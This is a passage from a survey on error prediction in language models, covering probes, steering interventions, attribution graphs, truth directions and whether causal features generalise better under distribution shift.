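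The probe's reading can also repair answers. When the probe and the model disagree, Ravulapalli and colleagues push the hidden state towards the word that the probe read:

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ u

Here u is a unit vector pointing from the average hidden state for the word the model gave to the average for the word the probe read, and α is 0.5. Across eight models, this push raised accuracy by an average of 0.168, with gains ranging from 0.007 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.430 for Pythia-1.4B. It fixed 10 to 67% of the errors, compared with 2 to 18% for a random push of the same size, but it also made 3 to 36% of the correct answers wrong.

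Ravulapalli and colleagues chose each probe's layer by how accurately the probe read the right word, not by intervention. So although the same reading detects errors and changes answers, this result should not count as a success for causal features. When the model was wrong and the probe was right, the reading cannot have determined the output. The score works on those prompts because the hidden state contains information that the model did not use.

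There is little sign that detection is better in models where the feature has more control over the answer, as we would expect if control made a feature a good detector. Pushing towards the right word fixed every error in Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but the detection score beat confidence by only 0.025 and 0.046 on these models. On Pythia-1.4B, the same push fixed 94% of errors and the score beat confidence by 0.269. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fits the expected pattern, since the push fixed the fewest errors there (18%) and the score did worse than confidence. The comparison is rough because the repair experiment used different prompts and the two most controllable models seldom made mistakes.

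### Where a probe's signal arises

A probe can depend on the process that produces the answer even if nobody chose its features for their causal role. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with probes that read the last layer at the end of a question and predict what share of the model's sampled answers will be right. It covered five datasets, mostly of factual questions, and eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

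In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of the question, such as a person's name, by replacing its input with zeros. They then restored the original hidden state at one location at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer (m) and the probe's score (p) recovered. If the same parts of the model produce both, they should recover in proportion:

(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_original − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_original − p_blanked)

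For instance, a location that brings the probe's score halfway back should also bring the answer's probability halfway back. In most cases, this rule explained over 60% of the variation between locations. Another experiment switched off one attention block or MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) at a time. The change in the probe's score predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though it typically explained only about a third of the variation.

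The probe's signal therefore seems to be largely a by-product of recalling the answer, which helps explain why causal-agnostic probes work at all. But Teplica and colleagues note that such probes struggle on data unlike their training data, so a signal can arise in the mechanism that answers the question and still transfer badly.

Their restoration test also covers few of the cases that matter most for error prediction. They excluded questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, because there was hardly any correct recall to restore. They suggest that when the model is confidently wrong, the probe may respond to the path that leads to the wrong answer. That would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes do much worse on errors that depend on familiar associations.

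### Predictors built from the traced computation

A predictor can use a map of how the model arrived at its output, instead of reading one hidden state. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, made such a map for each step of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's written reasoning. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs with only a few features active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the entries of a hidden state. Each map, called an attribution graph, connects input tokens, active features and possible output tokens.

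He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, apply the same approach to computer code and define the strength of the connection from node i to node j as

w_ij = a_i × (v_in,j · J_ij v_out,i)

Node i has activation a_i and writes to the hidden state along the direction v_out,i. The matrix J_ij describes how that contribution changes on its way to node j, which reads along the direction v_in,j. The formula treats attention as fixed, so it approximates the computation for a particular input.

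Both methods fit decision trees to summary figures rather than to the graph itself. These figures include the number of active features, how strongly they are active and how densely they are connected, and the trees use them to predict whether the step or line of code is right. The table gives AUROC for Zhao and colleagues' classifier on arithmetic, Boolean logic and GSM8K. The baseline is the best of the other methods on each test set, which in all three cases was a score computed from the model's logits, with no training on correctness labels.

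| Tested on | Best baseline | Fitted on arithmetic | Fitted on logic | Fitted on GSM8K | Fitted on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In distribution, the graphs are much more informative than anything else tested. A linear probe on the averaged hidden states reached only 0.54 on arithmetic and 0.56 on GSM8K. But when the graph classifier was trained on one task and tested on another, it beat the baseline in only one of six cases, from arithmetic to logic. Training on all three tasks recovered most of the loss, but that training set includes examples of the test task, so the last column doesn't measure performance on a task the classifier has never seen.

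A classifier trained on a trace of the computation can still learn shortcuts. The connections in the graph describe causal influence, but the number of connections isn't a step in the computation, and the classifier can use any summary statistic that accompanied correct answers in its training data. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether hidden-state probes would have lost more performance on the same transfers, so the graphs could still be more robust than the probes.

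Some features in the graphs do affect errors. When the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. After Zhao and colleagues set a highly active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model reached the right answer, 147. This case study supports the diagnosis of that one error, but not the claim that the classifier's summary figures are causal.

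He and colleagues report more encouraging results. They found signals of correctness in the small model Gemma-2-2B that were robust to changes of syntax between Python, C++ and Java. They translated the same programming tasks into each language, so the shift is much narrower than the one from arithmetic to word problems. Another language model, GPT-4o, labeled each line, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual errors.

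### Directions that detect truth and directions that steer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions that detect truth across many subjects are poor at steering the model. If causal role made a feature robust, these directions should steer it well. The paper builds on work that includes Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, which reported that language models represent truth along a line in their hidden states. Researchers later pushed hidden states along such directions to make models more truthful.

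On Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But they were close to chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe fitted on all the data together worked on every kind, so a general direction existed even though fitting on one kind had not found it.

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all the datasets and removed its direction w, scaled to length 1, from every hidden state:

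h′ = h − (w · h) w

They fitted another probe on what remained and repeated this to collect several general directions. With those directions removed, a probe fitted on a single dataset had to use information specific to that dataset.

The steering test used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. Steering with specific directions raised log P(right) − log P(wrong) by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by about 0.93.

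The choice of test may explain the difference, because all the questions were factual, whereas the general direction also reflects whether the model is giving in to a user. The direction specific to that behaviour did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues also suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. A probe could then detect truth from the mixture even though the model never uses the mixture itself.

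The general probe was trained on examples of every kind of statement on which it did well. Its success shows that a direction can work across many kinds of statement without strongly affecting the model's answer, but not that it would work on a new kind. Most of the probes were also tested on prepared statements instead of the model's own mistakes, which further limits what they show about error prediction.

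The same study offers a different account of when probes transfer. It compares the direction fitted on one dataset, w_A, with the direction fitted on another, w_B, and gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary a lot:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Take w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second, and the entries are uncorrelated, the similarity is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98. The two probes rank the data almost identically, because the entry on which they disagree hardly varies.

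This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the directions. The near-perpendicular directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than they appear. The measure predicts transfer without any information about what the model uses. But computing it requires fitting a probe with labels from the new dataset, and anyone who has those labels could use the new probe instead.

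### Patterns that forecast behaviour without producing it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signs of how a model will behave after a distribution shift. They trained 270 small models to say whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the training data, a model could succeed by checking either that there were as many opening as closing parentheses or that they nested properly. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each but didn't nest, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

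Some models had attention heads that singled out the places where nesting breaks down. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on ordinary strings mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. They made up 68% of all the models that mostly followed the rule. On models held out from the analysis, having such a head predicted with an AUROC of 0.85 whether a model would mostly follow the rule. The training settings alone were a better predictor (0.95), but their AUROC fell to 0.54 on models trained with new settings, compared with 0.73 for the heads.

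Li and colleagues then flattened the models' attention, so that every head attended equally to all earlier tokens. In models with one type of head, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped carry it out. In models with another type, it strengthened the rule, so those heads had apparently been counteracting it, even though they were just as strongly associated with nesting.

This contrast is less damaging to the causal argument than it looks, because it appeared when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified the heads by behaviour on ordinary strings, as the forecast requires, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head.

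A second experiment separates prediction from causation more cleanly. In 79 models that turn English statements into questions, a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted which grammatical rule the model would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing these heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Other parts of the model could have compensated for their removal, though, and Li and colleagues present the experiment as proof that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it, not as a general result.

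Their task also differs from error prediction. They forecast which rule a whole model follows by comparing many models trained in similar ways. A correctness predictor has to distinguish right from wrong outputs of one model, and the presence of a head can't do that because every head in the model is there for all of its outputs. In error prediction too, though, a trace of the computation might reliably indicate what the computation will do, even if the trace has no effect of its own.

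### Why a successful intervention can mislead

These comparisons assume that an intervention reveals which features the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the paper on subspace interventions mentioned earlier, describes one way this assumption can fail. A swap can succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive, which the paper calls an interpretability illusion. A hidden state with three entries is enough to show how this happens.

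Let the variable v be 1 or −1, and suppose that on every input

h₁ = v, h₂ = 0, h₃ = v

The model answers yes when h₃ + 3h₂ is above zero. h₁ doesn't affect the answer, and h₂ is always zero in unmodified runs, so h₃ alone determines the answer in those runs. Swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with v = 1 into a run with v = −1 changes the hidden state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). h₃ + 3h₂ is then −1 + 3 = 2, so the answer changes from no to yes, as predicted.

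The swap works for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But the direction combines the entry h₁, which the model ignores, with h₂, which never varies. The swap turns a difference in h₁ into a value of h₂ that no ordinary input produces. Swapping h₁ and h₂ separately would reveal the problem here, because neither swap changes the output, but a researcher searching thousands of entries doesn't know in advance how to split the direction.

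Even with such a mistake, the feature could still help predict errors. Suppose a typo flips h₃ in a run with v = 1, so the model wrongly answers no, but leaves h₁ intact. Counterfactual simulation would copy the trace of h₁ into other runs, which would then answer yes. This contradicts the model's output, so the wrong answer would get a low score. As with feature B, the feature would help detect the error because it didn't produce the answer. If the typo flipped both entries, the wrong answer would get a high score.

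Ravulapalli and colleagues' repairs also show that what can change an answer may differ from what produced it. Pushing the hidden state towards the right word often corrects the model, even though the information about that word had not determined the output before the push.

The effect of an intervention can change with the inputs. Li and colleagues found that flattening attention in their parentheses models lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). They suggest that a model may have backup routes that work only on ordinary inputs. A researcher who locates a causal feature before the shift, as Huang and colleagues did, is therefore assuming that the feature keeps its role afterwards.

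### Causal features in tables of data

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the broadest test of whether causal features transfer better, though it doesn't study language models. It covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on data from some domains, such as certain groups of people, and tested them on others. They used published research and expert advice to pick out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking but not high blood pressure, which they classed as an effect of the disease.

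In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate on both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than models that used only causes of the outcome. In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy on new domains.

Part of the explanation is that the causal models had few features to use. Nastl and Hardt classed only 4 of 25 features as causes of diabetes, and 5 of 7,491 as causes of death in hospital. In seven tasks, models that used only causes often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Models that used every feature that might plausibly be a cause did better, but never better than models that used all the features.

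These results don't contradict the theory that causal relations are more stable, which assumes that no direct cause is missing. Even under that assumption, a predictor that uses only the causes is guaranteed only the smallest worst-case loss over arbitrarily large changes to the features. After a mild change, a predictor that also uses other correlations can do better. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind.

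Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features labelled causal were not stable. In the three datasets they re-examined, several of these features had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many of the others had hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured causes had distorted the relation. They also constructed data in which the outcome was

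y = a x + s (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features performed better than the model with x alone when s stayed at 1, but worse when s became −1.

Suppose the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. With enough training data, the average squared error is 1 + s²‖b‖² for the model with x alone and 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖² for the model with everything. The ranking changes when s is one half, so dropping r lowers the error only if the relation loses more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, although in their equation it helps to produce y. Their experiment therefore compares stable features with unstable ones, and stability decides the result.

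Error prediction differs from these tasks in two ways. Researchers can identify causes by intervening on a language model, whereas Nastl and Hardt had to rely on expert judgement. But their causes affect the outcome being predicted, while Huang and colleagues' features are causes only of the model's answer, so even identifying them perfectly wouldn't guarantee a stable relation to correctness.
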